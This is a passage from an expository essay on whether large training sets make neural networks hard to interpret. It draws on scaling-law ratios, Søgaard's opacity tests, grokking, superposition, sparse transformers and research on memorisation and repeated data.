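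The best ratio isn't always 20, either. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a best ratio of around 10 to 12 on two other collections of web text. For training runs of 10^26 operations or more, Besiroglu and colleagues could only narrow the best ratio to between 4 and 40.

### Small models trained on trillions of tokens

The rule gives the best model for a given training cost, but a developer also pays every time somebody uses the model. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the 8-billion-parameter model in the table costs about a ninth as much to run as the 70-billion-parameter one, and its loss is only 0.05 higher. That trade-off is worthwhile for a company with millions of users, and *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) gives lower running costs as the reason developers routinely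 train small models on far more text than the rule recommends. It also finds that the extra training is worthwhile when a developer lets the model attempt each question several times.

The ratio has changed greatly as a result. In the next table, the figures for GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla come from Hoffmann and colleagues, and those for Llama 3 8B and Olmo 3 7B come from *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026). The last row comes from Liquid AI's model card (its published description) for *LFM2.5-2.6B-Base*.

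| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 2021 | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 2025 | 7 billion | 6 trillion | 860 |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 2026 | 2.69 billion | 34 trillion | 12,600 |

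The model in the last row was trained on more than 100 times as much text as GPT-3 but has about one sixty-fifth as many parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, 34 trillion tokens would correspond to 1.7 trillion parameters, over 600 times as many as the model has. Its developer, Liquid AI, wanted it to run on a phone, and a phone's memory and speed limit the number of parameters however much training text there is.

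In something close to an experiment, Liquid AI also extended the training of its 1.2-billion-parameter design from 10 trillion tokens to 28 trillion. The training set nearly tripled, to about 23,000 tokens per parameter, but the model stayed in the same size class.

These cases are not unusual. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) collects published figures for 257 models and gives separate medians for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of them.

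| Type of model | Median training tokens per parameter |
|---|---|
| Dense, under 1 billion parameters | 6,800 |
| Dense, 1 to 10 billion | 1,040 |
| Dense, 10 to 100 billion | 210 |
| Mixture-of-experts, counting only the parameters in use | 1,640 |

These counts include repeated text, so a text used four times counts four times. But even if every dense model with 1 to 10 billion parameters had trained on its text four times, the median would still be 260 unique tokens per parameter, or 13 times Chinchilla's ratio.

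The medians also suggest that developers now train models of very different sizes on broadly similar amounts of text. From the smallest dense models to the largest, the ratio of tokens to parameters falls by a factor of about 32, while the typical number of parameters rises perhaps a hundredfold, so the amount of training text rises only about threefold. If developers still increased tokens in proportion to parameters, the ratio would stay about the same.

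Developers can also reduce the number of parameters by changing a model's architecture. *Hyperloop Transformers* describes a design that runs the same layers several times, reusing their parameters on each pass. When both were trained on 100 billion tokens, a model of this kind with 136 million parameters predicted text almost as well as an ordinary one with 238 million. The smaller model isn't necessarily easier to understand, because each of its parameters is used at several stages of the calculation.

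### How far developers choose the size

Plentiful data gives developers a reason to build larger networks. According to the corrected formula, doubling the training text of a model like LFM2.5-2.6B would lower its loss by about 0.005, while doubling its parameters would lower it by about 0.054. Once a small model has trained on trillions of tokens, its size limits it far more than any shortage of text. The exact numbers are not very reliable, because Hoffmann and colleagues' largest training sets in these experiments had about 500 billion tokens, a small fraction of 34 trillion. But Huang and colleagues fitted a newer formula to their own models and also found that the loss depends mostly on whichever is scarcer, parameters or data.

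So the technical case for blaming data volume is strong for some methods but weak for neural networks, the models people usually have in mind. A nearest-neighbour model grows with its data by design. A decision tree often does too, although better pruning can prevent much of the useless growth, and a developer can cut the tree to any size. In a neural network, more data makes extra parameters more useful, but the developer decides whether to add them after weighing the costs of training and running the model, so even a company with 34 trillion tokens can choose a model that fits on a phone.

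Choosing a small training set does not guarantee a readable model. If the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter held even for a set of 133 million tokens, about three years' reading for one person, the matching model would have 6.7 million parameters. Reading these numbers aloud at one per second would take most of a working year, and the listener would still not know why the model gives a particular answer. The developer could also ignore the ratio and train a model 1,000 times larger on the same text.

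## Why models trained on little data can still be opaque

A huge network trained on a tiny data set may be just as hard for experts to understand as one trained on the whole web. The main argument against blaming data volume for opacity is that a trained model computes its outputs from the input, its parameters and its architecture, without using the training set. If experts can't explain why it gives a certain output, the obstacle must lie in the parameters or the architecture, so using less data helps only if it changes one of these. Søgaard, who distinguished inference-opacity from training-opacity, developed the most systematic version of this argument.

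### Søgaard's test

To find what makes models opaque, Søgaard starts with a model that experts can read, adds one property, and checks whether the model becomes opaque. He rejects the reverse method, which removes a suspect property from an opaque network to see whether the network becomes clear, because a network may have several sources of opacity at once. Similarly, shortening a book's long sentences will not make it easy to read if its subject is also hard.

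Søgaard starts with small decision trees and small Naive Bayes classifiers. A Naive Bayes spam filter records how often each word occurs in spam and in genuine mail, then multiplies these frequencies to judge a new message. He applies the test to five properties that most neural networks have and that other writers have blamed for opacity.

| Property | Enough to cause inference-opacity? | Enough to cause training-opacity? |
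|---|---|---|
| Size (very many parameters) | Yes | No |
| Continuity (values on a sliding scale) | No | No |
| Nonlinearity (effects that don't simply add up) | No | No |
| Instrumentality (internal quantities with no given meaning) | No | No |
| Incrementality (learning from a few examples at a time) | No | Yes, if the order of the examples can affect the result |

He illustrates the effect of size with film reviews. A Naive Bayes classifier may label a short review positive because four positive words outweigh two negative ones, which anyone can follow. If thousands of words matter, nobody can keep track of how they all weigh against each other. But an expert can explain where any single parameter came from by counting one word in the training set, so a large Naive Bayes model is not training-opaque.

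Continuity and nonlinearity don't explain opacity, because his readable models already have them. Naive Bayes uses probabilities, which are continuous, and decision trees are nonlinear, as is any income tax with a threshold. To test instrumentality, he adds a compound quantity, such as mass (volume times density), to a small decision tree, and the tree stays readable.

Incremental training can make it hard to explain how a model got its parameters, even when experts can understand what those parameters do. A network with only two parameters can be training-opaque in this way, because each parameter is the sum of thousands of small adjustments made in an order that nobody recorded.

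The test relies on judgement, since Søgaard decides whether a model has become opaque by asking whether people could follow it. It can also miss properties that cause opacity only in combination. Søgaard replies that he has found no small inference-opaque model in the literature, however it was trained, and he proposes the bold hypothesis that none exist. He admits that he has not proved that size is the only source of inference-opacity.

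### Identical networks with different histories

One of Søgaard's arguments bears directly on data volume, though he doesn't test its effect. Suppose training on a million examples leaves a network with certain parameters. Networks usually start with random parameters, so a second network could, by extraordinary luck, start with the same ones before seeing any data. The two networks are identical, so an expert who cannot explain one cannot explain the other. Inference-opacity therefore depends on a network's parameters, not on how it got them.

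Søgaard's argument is correct, but it does not show that data volume is irrelevant. Two identical models are equally opaque regardless of how much data each was trained on, yet training on more data could still produce a more opaque model. It could make the model larger, as often happens with decision trees. It could also change the values of the parameters but not their number, so that a network stores different features or uses a method that is harder to follow. The argument rules out neither possibility, and only experiments can settle how much each one matters.

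We can apply his test to data volume. The toy spam filter has three readable parameters no matter how many e-mails it learns from, so data volume alone is not enough to cause inference-opacity. But more data can worsen training-opacity in a network that learns incrementally, because each extra training step adds to the history that someone would have to explain.

### How small a readable network has to be

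Whether the hypothesis about small models holds depends on what counts as small. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mathematical explanations of how networks behave, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks that perform simple tasks and have between 8 and 1,408 parameters each. One family finds the position of the second-largest number in a list.

For lists of two numbers, a network with 10 parameters is enough. ARC's researchers calculated from its parameters that it should err about once in 13,000 tries, very close to its measured error rate. They also more or less understand a network with 32 parameters that handles three numbers. The next one they studied closely has 432 parameters, handles ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They found that one of its 16 neurons roughly tracks the largest number so far and that several others track the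 largest number with one entry left out. But most of the remaining 11 neurons have denser connections, and the researchers could not fully explain the network.

ARC's standard is much stricter than Søgaard's. It requires an explanation that lets someone estimate the network's accuracy without testing it on random lists, so the 432-parameter network isn't a clear counterexample to his hypothesis. Still, its parameters would fit on one sheet of paper, and a research team worked hard on them without fully explaining them. For the hypothesis to hold for such networks by ARC's standard, "small" may have to mean a few dozen parameters, far too few for most practical uses.

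### A network trained on 3,830 sums

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the architecture behind most language models, to add whole numbers from 0 to 112. The count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 is 37. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, or about 3,830. A person could read them all in an afternoon and state the rule they follow in one sentence.

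Judging by its dimensions, the network has about 227,000 parameters, or nearly 60 for each training example. It learned to solve almost all the sums that the researchers had held back from training, but neither the examples nor a glance at the parameters revealed how. Nanda and colleagues had to reverse-engineer the network to find that it used trigonometry.

The network first turns each number into a position on a circle. It converts a number a into the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency, and it stores the cosine and sine of that angle. It does the same for b. It then combines the stored values according to two identities from school trigonometry:

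cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

These give the position of the sum on the circle. Finally, the network scores every possible answer c from 0 to 112 with a third identity:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

The score is 1 if c is the right answer and lower otherwise. With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost 1. At frequency 14, for instance, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores for five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At the other four, the same wrong answer scores −0.99, 0.82, 0.99 and −0.42. If all five count equally, the wrong answer's total is 1.4, while the right answer's is 5.

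Nanda and colleagues supported this account with several kinds of evidence. The network's internal values rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs changed, as rotation around a circle would produce. Of the 512 neurons in its main layer, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency, and when the researchers replaced those neurons' values with the formula's, the loss rose by only 3%. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network much worse, while removing everything except the five cut its loss by 70%. The replacements and removals are the strongest evidence, because a regular pattern inside a network might play no part in producing the answer.

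The researchers found broadly the same method when they trained on a different fraction of the possible sums, but changing the architecture can change the method. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that networks without attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, can solve these sums without the trigonometric identities. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes another method, called "pizza", and notes that one network may use several methods in parallel. Someone who had read every training example would still not know which method a particular network used.

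The case fits Søgaard's view that a network's size causes inference-opacity, since this network was very large for its task. It also shows that experts can sometimes overcome this opacity, although the analysis took a lot of manual work and the task had one exact rule.

### Readable models fitted to millions of rows

A model trained on a huge data set can also be readable. An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. A bank's model might have ten curves, including one for income and one for missed payments. A loan officer can look up an applicant's position on each curve and see how many points that input added to or took from the score. The model has the same ten curves whether the bank fits it to ten thousand loans or ten million.

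More data can even make the explanation more trustworthy. The uncertainty in a simple model's estimates shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of rows, so 100 times as much data cuts it to a tenth. Suppose a model estimates from 1,000 loans that a missed payment should lower an applicant's score by 8 points, give or take 5. With 100,000 loans, the margin would be about half a point. The officer's explanation is equally simple either way, but with the smaller data set it might be badly wrong.

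If income and rent rise and fall together, an additive model may divide the points between them almost arbitrarily, so each curve will be misleading even though it is easy to read. A bank that adds thousands of inputs to such a model will also run into the problem from Søgaard's film review example.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should use inherently interpretable models for decisions in areas such as medicine and criminal justice. She thinks that keeping a black box and adding a second method to explain it is likely to perpetuate bad practice. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) expresses doubt that any high-stakes decision requires a black box, and says that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model. If so, much of the opacity in these fields results from a choice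 of method.

Søgaard's work contains the reply that some problems have no accurate solution based on only a few factors, so a readable model of them would have to be less accurate. How often this happens is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between loan decisions and language. More recently, researchers have tried to make neural networks themselves easier to read, which requires knowing why their parts are so much harder to interpret than the curves of an additive model.

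### Superposition

A neuron in a network combines numbers from the previous layer into one new number. In language models, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated features, which are properties of the input such as "this is a coin". This makes it hard for experts to interpret a network one neuron at a time. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons.

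*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with very small networks that compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then try to restore the list. In the simplest case, a network stores two features in one number. For example, it can add 1 for a coin in a picture and subtract 1 for a dog.

| Picture | Stored number | What the network recovers |
|---|---|---|
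| Coin only | 1 | Coin |
| Dog only | −1 | Dog |
| Neither | 0 | Neither |
| Both | 0 | Neither |

Sharing the number fails only when a picture contains both a coin and a dog. If each appears independently in 5% of pictures, both appear in 0.25%. A network that stored only coins and always predicted "no dog" would be wrong in 5%. But if each appeared in 90% of pictures, sharing the number would fail in 81% of them, while storing only coins and always predicting "dog" would fail in 10%. Superposition is therefore worthwhile when features are rare.

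Elhage and colleagues also trained a network to store five features in two numbers. When the features were common, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When they were rare, it stored all five in directions spaced like the corners of a pentagon. If the first feature points along the first number, the five features change that number by 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A value of 0.31 could therefore mean that the second feature is present, that the fifth is, or that the first is weakly present. Someone who reads both numbers can tell these cases apart, but neither number corresponds to a single feature.

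The network can recover the features because its last step can subtract a little from each output and then sets negative values to zero, which removes most of the interference between features. Without this nonlinear step, superposition never benefits the network. Søgaard was right that nonlinearity alone does not make a model opaque, but it lets a network mix features when there are too few neurons to represent them separately. A test that adds one property at a time would not detect this combined effect.

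The amount of superposition depends on how rare and important the features are and how many neurons the network has for them. Even a small data set can contain many rare features. Superposition also depends on training settings such as weight decay, which pushes a network's parameters towards zero. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) gave toy networks 1,000 features to store in between 10 and 100 numbers. They varied the strength of weight decay and how much more common some features were than others. Across the mixes they tested, weight decay controlled the degree of superposition. Networks stored about as many features as they had numbers when weight decay was strong, and nearly all 1,000 in superposition when it was weak. The experiment does not show what happens when training data are limited, because the networks received new examples at every step.

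Liu and colleagues also found strong superposition in four families of open language models, which have to represent more than 50,000 tokens with at most a few thousand numbers. But superposition may explain less of the difficulty than the toy networks suggest. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers can describe a language model's computations as compactly with its neurons as with the features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to separate mixed features.

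### Changing the architecture while keeping the data

If crowding makes neurons hard to read, a less crowded architecture should help even when the training data stay the same. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested this with unusually good controls in *Sparse Transformer*. They trained 35 small language models on the same children's stories, in the same order and with the same random seed, varying only how many neurons each layer had and how many could be active at once.

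To measure how readable a neuron was, the researchers had an AI model describe the passages that activated it most strongly. The model then used only that description to predict whether the neuron would be active in new passages. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 86.6% |
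| Dense, same width | 8,192 | None | 66.7% |
| Dense, predicts text equally well | 1,024 | None | 60.5% |

The two models with 8,192 neurons per layer had the same training data and the same number of parameters, so the gap of 20 percentage points between them came from the limit on active neurons. But the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the narrower dense model to predict text equally well.

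Korznikov and colleagues then trained a smaller layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. It did nearly the same job, but each of its neurons mixed about 150 of the original ones. One neuron combined words for body parts, verbs after "they" and expressions of time. This mixing made the smaller layer harder to read, so a smaller model isn't always easier to understand.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI limited the connections between neurons instead. They trained models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest parameters to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one parameter in 1,000 was nonzero. They then searched each model for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do each of 20 simple tasks. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those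 in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close a quotation with the right mark, single or double. The circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention component later uses the detector to find the opening mark, then copies the other neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark.

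Another circuit determines how many brackets to close at the end of a list. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. It did, and long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability. The explanation let the researchers predict a failure they had not yet seen, which is better evidence of understanding than a neat diagram.

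The team also enlarged the models while keeping the number of non-zero parameters fixed. The larger models predicted code better and had smaller circuits. Søgaard's claim about size needs refining, since adding parameters can make a network easier to understand if nearly all of them are zero.

Gao and colleagues estimate that these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Interpreting each of three circuits took about a day of a researcher's time, and the team had chosen those three because they looked simple. The team also could not easily keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists this size limit and the amount of computation as unsolved problems.

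A February 2026 replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main results but found evidence that the circuits do not match what the full models compute. A small circuit may perform a task in a different way from the full model. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that their method of checking circuits was imperfect.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one parameter at a time without choosing tasks in advance, had an AI model describe where the predictions changed, and checked the description on new text. In OpenAI's sparse model, 15% of the non-zero parameters they sampled had a short description that held up reliably. When they compared two models of the same design, trained on the same collection of stories, the share was 9.6% in the sparse model and 1.5%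 in the dense one. Sparsity helped a great deal, but most of the non-zero parameters in the sparse models still had no reliable short description.

Part of the remaining difficulty may come from the tasks themselves. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable language models may do complex things in ways that can't be described simply.

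## What networks learn from few examples and from many

Experiments that vary the training data and keep the architecture fixed mostly suggest that networks trained on more data are easier to understand. A network tends to memorise its examples one by one if it has too few, but to learn general features or methods if it has enough varied ones, and people have a better chance of recognising those. This is evidence against the claim that a larger training set makes a network opaque by changing the values of its parameters.

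Large networks can memorise a great deal. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* describes training a standard image network on 1.2 million photographs with labels chosen at random from 1,000 categories. The network still learned the assigned label for 95.2% of them, which it could only do by memorising. With correct labels, the same kind of network learns patterns that work on new photographs. The architecture allows both, so the data must help determine which one happens.

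### Storing examples or storing features

The difference is clearest in a toy network. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in toy networks trained on an endless supply of new examples. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained a similar network on a fixed set of T examples and varied T.

Each example is a list of 10,000 features. A feature is absent with a probability of 99.9% and otherwise has a random strength, so a typical example contains about ten features. The network compresses the list x into two numbers, h, and then tries to restore it:

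h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W holds two parameters for each feature. The network uses W first to compress the list and then to restore it. The other parameters, b, add a constant to each output, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The network has 30,000 parameters regardless of T.

When T is small, the network spaces the examples evenly around a circle, so that five examples form a pentagon and six a hexagon. This works because two examples share a feature only about 1% of the time. If the network receives the third of five examples, h lands on the third corner of the pentagon, and the parameters turn that corner back into the ten or so features of that example. The network has learned the five examples rather than any individual feature.

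When T is large, the network instead arranges five of the 10,000 features in a pentagon and largely ignores the rest. Two numbers can't hold all 10,000, but these five occur in many examples, so storing them also helps with examples outside the training set.

To measure which strategy a network uses, Henighan and colleagues calculated how much of the available space each example has to itself:

Dᵢ = |hᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ĥᵢ · hⱼ)²

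Here hᵢ is the pair of numbers for example i, and ĥᵢ is the same pair scaled to length 1. The sum covers all the examples, including i, and grows when others lie along the same line as i. In a pentagon with corners at distance 1 from the centre, the five terms are the squares of 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, which add up to 2.5. Each example therefore has 1/2.5, or 0.4, of a dimension. T examples in a regular polygon share the two dimensions equally, so each gets 2/T.

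The same formula works for features if each feature's two parameters in W replace hᵢ. In small-data networks, the examples score 2/T and the features score close to zero. In large-data networks, five features score high and everything else scores close to zero. The five score noticeably less than 0.4 because the small contributions of the other 9,995 features add up to a significant part of the sum.

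Between these extremes, the researchers found that the network represented neither examples nor features tidily. Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, repeated the experiment and found the same three ranges, but at different training set sizes.

| Change in the network | Original experiment | Jermyn's replication |
|---|---|---|
| Neat storage of examples breaks down | About 700 examples | About 100 |
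| General features appear | About 5,000 | About 20,000 |

Neither he nor the original team could explain the discrepancy. In the middle range, adding data made the network worse at restoring new examples, but adding still more made it better. This is a form of double descent, a pattern in which error falls, rises and then falls again as the training set or the model grows. Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student, also found this pattern with a tenth as many features and with several other network designs.

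Jermyn tested two explanations for when a network switches from storing examples to learning general features. One is that a feature has to recur in different combinations before the network can separate it from the examples that contain it. If the only picture with a coin also shows a dog, nothing in the data indicates that coins and dogs are different things. When Jermyn made features rarer or more common, the switch always came once each feature had appeared roughly ten times. For features that occur in 0.1% of examples, that takes about 10,000 examples, which is between the two results in the table. The match was less close for networks that compress the list into more than two numbers. The other explanation is that the network switches when it runs out of room for examples. In that case, stronger weight decay, which keeps parameters small, should have made it switch sooner, but it didn't.

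Some of this depended on how well the training had worked. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), which describes its results as preliminary, attributes the messy middle range to training runs that failed to find the best parameters. In better runs, memorising gave the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, by which point each feature had appeared about 500 times. Above about 1,000 examples, these networks stored clusters of similar examples instead of single ones. The contrast between the two strategies remains, but ten appearances per feature is not a general threshold.

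### Training levels in a video game

In a less artificial experiment from 2020, researchers trained networks to play CoinRun, a game in which a figure runs and jumps past saws and enemies to reach a coin. Software generates the levels at random, so the researchers could choose how many different levels each network trained on. They trained two networks for each number of levels. Two researchers then independently judged whether each of eight features in each network consistently picked out the same kind of object, and whether its effect on the network's estimate of success made sense.

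The table gives the mean of the four ratings and the mean success rate of the two networks.

| Training levels | Features judged interpretable | Success on unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 63% |
| 300 | 13% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 35% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 97% |
| 30,000 | 85% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 84% | 99% |

Every network completed more than 99% of the levels it had trained on, so training performance did not distinguish them. A network trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each level lasts, and its features picked out irrelevant objects in the background. In a network trained on a wide range of levels, the researchers found features for coins, saws and enemies. They checked these by editing the network's parameters so that it could not detect saws. The share of levels it failed because of saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its other failures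 hardly changed.

The researchers proposed the diversity hypothesis, which holds that a network usually forms interpretable features at a given level of abstraction, such as whole objects, if and only if its training data vary enough at that level. CoinRun varies the layout of objects, and the network's clear features were for objects. The game has only a few visual patterns, and the features that detect them seemed to be mostly memorised colour arrangements. Its rules are also few and simple, and the network's most abstract features were mixtures that the researchers found hard to decipher.

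The "only if" half has a plausible explanation. When the data vary little, a network can do well by memorising, so nothing in training favours features that work more widely. The "if" half is weaker, because a feature also has to matter for the task. When the researchers randomised how the objects looked, one of their main methods for visualising features worked no better.

The researchers acknowledged weaknesses in the experiment. The scoring was subjective, and for one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other judged 8.75% interpretable. Nobody told the raters how many levels a network had seen, but they could partly guess the number from the display. They also stopped rating once the trend looked clear, which can exaggerate a trend. The researchers called the results illustrative and the hypothesis highly unproven.

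Even so, all four ratings rose by at least 38 percentage points between 1,000 and 10,000 levels, which is hard to attribute to noise. Below 1,000 levels, more variety improved the networks' play but did not make them easier to interpret. Variety may therefore aid interpretation only once a network has trained on enough levels to stop relying on memorization.

### The critical data-set size

Some networks switch from memorising to generalising during training. At first they get all the training examples right but do badly on new ones. After much longer training on the same examples, they get the new ones right too. Researchers call this grokking. The network that Nanda and colleagues found adding numbers with trigonometry learned its method this way.

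Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed that the amount of data determines which method wins. A network can do the sums by looking up stored answers or by using the general method. Training with weight decay minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on the size of the parameters:

total loss = prediction error + α × ½ × (sum of the squared parameters)

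The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. A look-up table has to store more with each new sum, while the general method does not. Suppose, for simplicity, that each stored answer adds one unit to the penalty and the general method adds 1,500 units however many sums there are. With 1,000 sums the table has the smaller penalty, and with 3,000 the general method does. The critical data-set size is the point where the two penalties are equal. Networks usually learn the look-up table first because they can learn it faster, which explains the delay in grokking.

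Varma and colleagues tested memorisation and the trigonometric method separately. They trained some networks on random answers, which a network can only memorise, and found that larger training sets required larger parameters for equally confident predictions. Networks that used the trigonometric method showed no such trend.

The theory also made a more surprising prediction, that a network could lose its general method if it was trained further on too few examples. The team took a network that could already do every sum and continued training it on a small subset of the same sums. Below a certain subset size, its accuracy on the remaining sums fell from 100% to nearly zero, and changing the strength of the weight decay had almost no effect on that threshold. The network had received no new or contradictory data. According to the theory, removing examples had made memorising more efficient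 than the general method again. A person could read the smaller training set more quickly, but the network trained on it would no longer rely on the general method that researchers know how to explain.

Near the critical size, the two methods can coexist. In 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training examples, slightly above the team's estimate of the critical size, at least six networks settled at a middling accuracy, such as 83%. Nanda and colleagues used about 3,830 examples, well above this range.

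The theory is incomplete, because grokking also occurs, more slowly, without weight decay. Varma and colleagues expect no such sharp threshold in realistic tasks, where a network needs many methods that differ in efficiency and in how long they take to learn. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (Zhu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) supports this with results from text classification. The researchers trained small networks to tell positive from negative film reviews. As they added reviews, accuracy on new ones rose gradually from about 67% to about 80%. On a larger set of reviews from Yelp, cutting the data to a tenth lowered performance by only about 5%.

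The critical training set size also depends on the network, though researchers disagree about how. Zhu and colleagues found that larger networks needed more film reviews before they generalised. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, found the reverse for modular addition, where doubling the network's width cut the number of examples needed from about 4,000 to about 3,000. They also explain double descent as networks grow. A very small network can't memorise everything, so it has to learn some of the rule. A somewhat larger one can memorise the whole training set and does worse on new sums, while an even larger one learns the general method.

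A network with enough room to memorise its training examples may still learn the general rule first. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, treat the outcome as a race between memorising and generalising. In their experiments with small transformers, memorising the data took about 12 × e^(11.1f) passes through it, where f is the fraction of the network's capacity that the data would fill. This gives 37 passes when the data would fill 10% of capacity, and about 3,100 at 50%. A small network may therefore find the rule long before it could have memorised the examples. Their formulas predicted that no size of network would consistently memorise first with more than about 14,000 training examples, and tests on larger sets fitted this prediction.

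More data does not always speed up learning, however. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) describes networks trained to fill in a table that scores how well two strings of letters match. The networks learned the rule in the fewest training steps when they had an intermediate number of examples. The paper suggests that small samples contain accidental regularities that make a rule easier to pick up, and that these fade as the sample grows. More data did not slow learning in the same way for three-digit multiplication. These results concern how fast a network learns, and a slower network may still learn the same rule.

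### Variety matters more than volume

In most of these experiments, the larger training sets were also more varied. CoinRun comes closest to separating size from variety, because a network can play the same 100 levels repeatedly and so train on any number of frames but only 100 layouts.

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) separated the size of the training set from its composition more carefully. They trained networks on invented facts of the same form as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", together with facts that follow from such pairs, like the year Barack's wife was born. In one set-up, a network had learned its training facts almost perfectly after 14,000 steps but could derive only 9.2% of the conclusions it had not seen in training. It needed about 50 times as many steps to derive nearly all of them.

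The networks generalised much sooner when the training set had more derived facts for each basic fact. With a ratio of 18 to one, they got 96.7% of new conclusions right by the time they had learned the training set. Enlarging the whole set while keeping the ratio at nine to one hardly changed the pattern. The researchers concluded that earlier work should have described a critical data distribution rather than a critical data size.

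Early in training, the networks' internal workings suggested that they linked each question directly to its memorised answer. After grokking, the lower layers found the first fact (the wife) and the upper layers used it to look up the second (her year of birth). People can follow and check those two steps, which they can't do with thousands of separate associations. But however long they trained, the networks never learned to combine facts that had appeared only on their own in training, because the upper layers had no copy of those facts. A developer who wants a network to use a general method therefore needs examples that exercise every part of the method. Adding more examples that leave out the same parts won't help.

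### What repeated data does

Under proposals to use small training sets, a developer training a large model would have to repeat the data, which adds volume without variety. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with a billion parameters would go through a set of 133 million tokens about 150 times.

Even one repeated example can displace a general feature. In a variant of the toy experiment with 30,000 examples, Jermyn included one example five times. That example took up one corner of the network's pentagon, leaving room for only four general features.

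Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, found a similar effect in language models. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, of which typically 90% were unique and the rest were copies of a small subset. Repeating a larger subset a few times or a tiny one very many times did little harm, and the most harm came between these extremes. When 0.1% of the data appeared 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters performed about as well as a model half its size. The team suspects that a subset of this size is small enough to memorise but large enough that memorising it uses up much of the model's capacity.

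Repeated data did heavy damage to induction heads, a general mechanism that researchers understand unusually well. Induction heads are pairs of attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it, which lets a model continue a repeated passage it never saw in training. When 3% of the training data was repeated at the worst rate, models predicted ordinary text as well as a model at most 15% smaller, but copied a repeated paragraph of *Harry Potter* only as well as a model one-third their size. The induction heads also deteriorated more than general performance did.

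These models all trained on the same amount of text regardless of size, but researchers no longer usually compare models this way. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the experiment with training sets proportional to model size. A tenth of the tokens again came from repeated documents. The most harmful number of copies fell from about 1,400 for a model with 34 million parameters to about 155 for one with 344 million. With about 155 copies, the larger model did only as well as one trained without repetition using two-thirds of the computation.

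Repetition also makes models more likely to reproduce their training text, as *FictionalQA* (2025) notes in a review of earlier studies. Carefully removing duplicates shrinks the training set, reduces this copying, and often improves performance.

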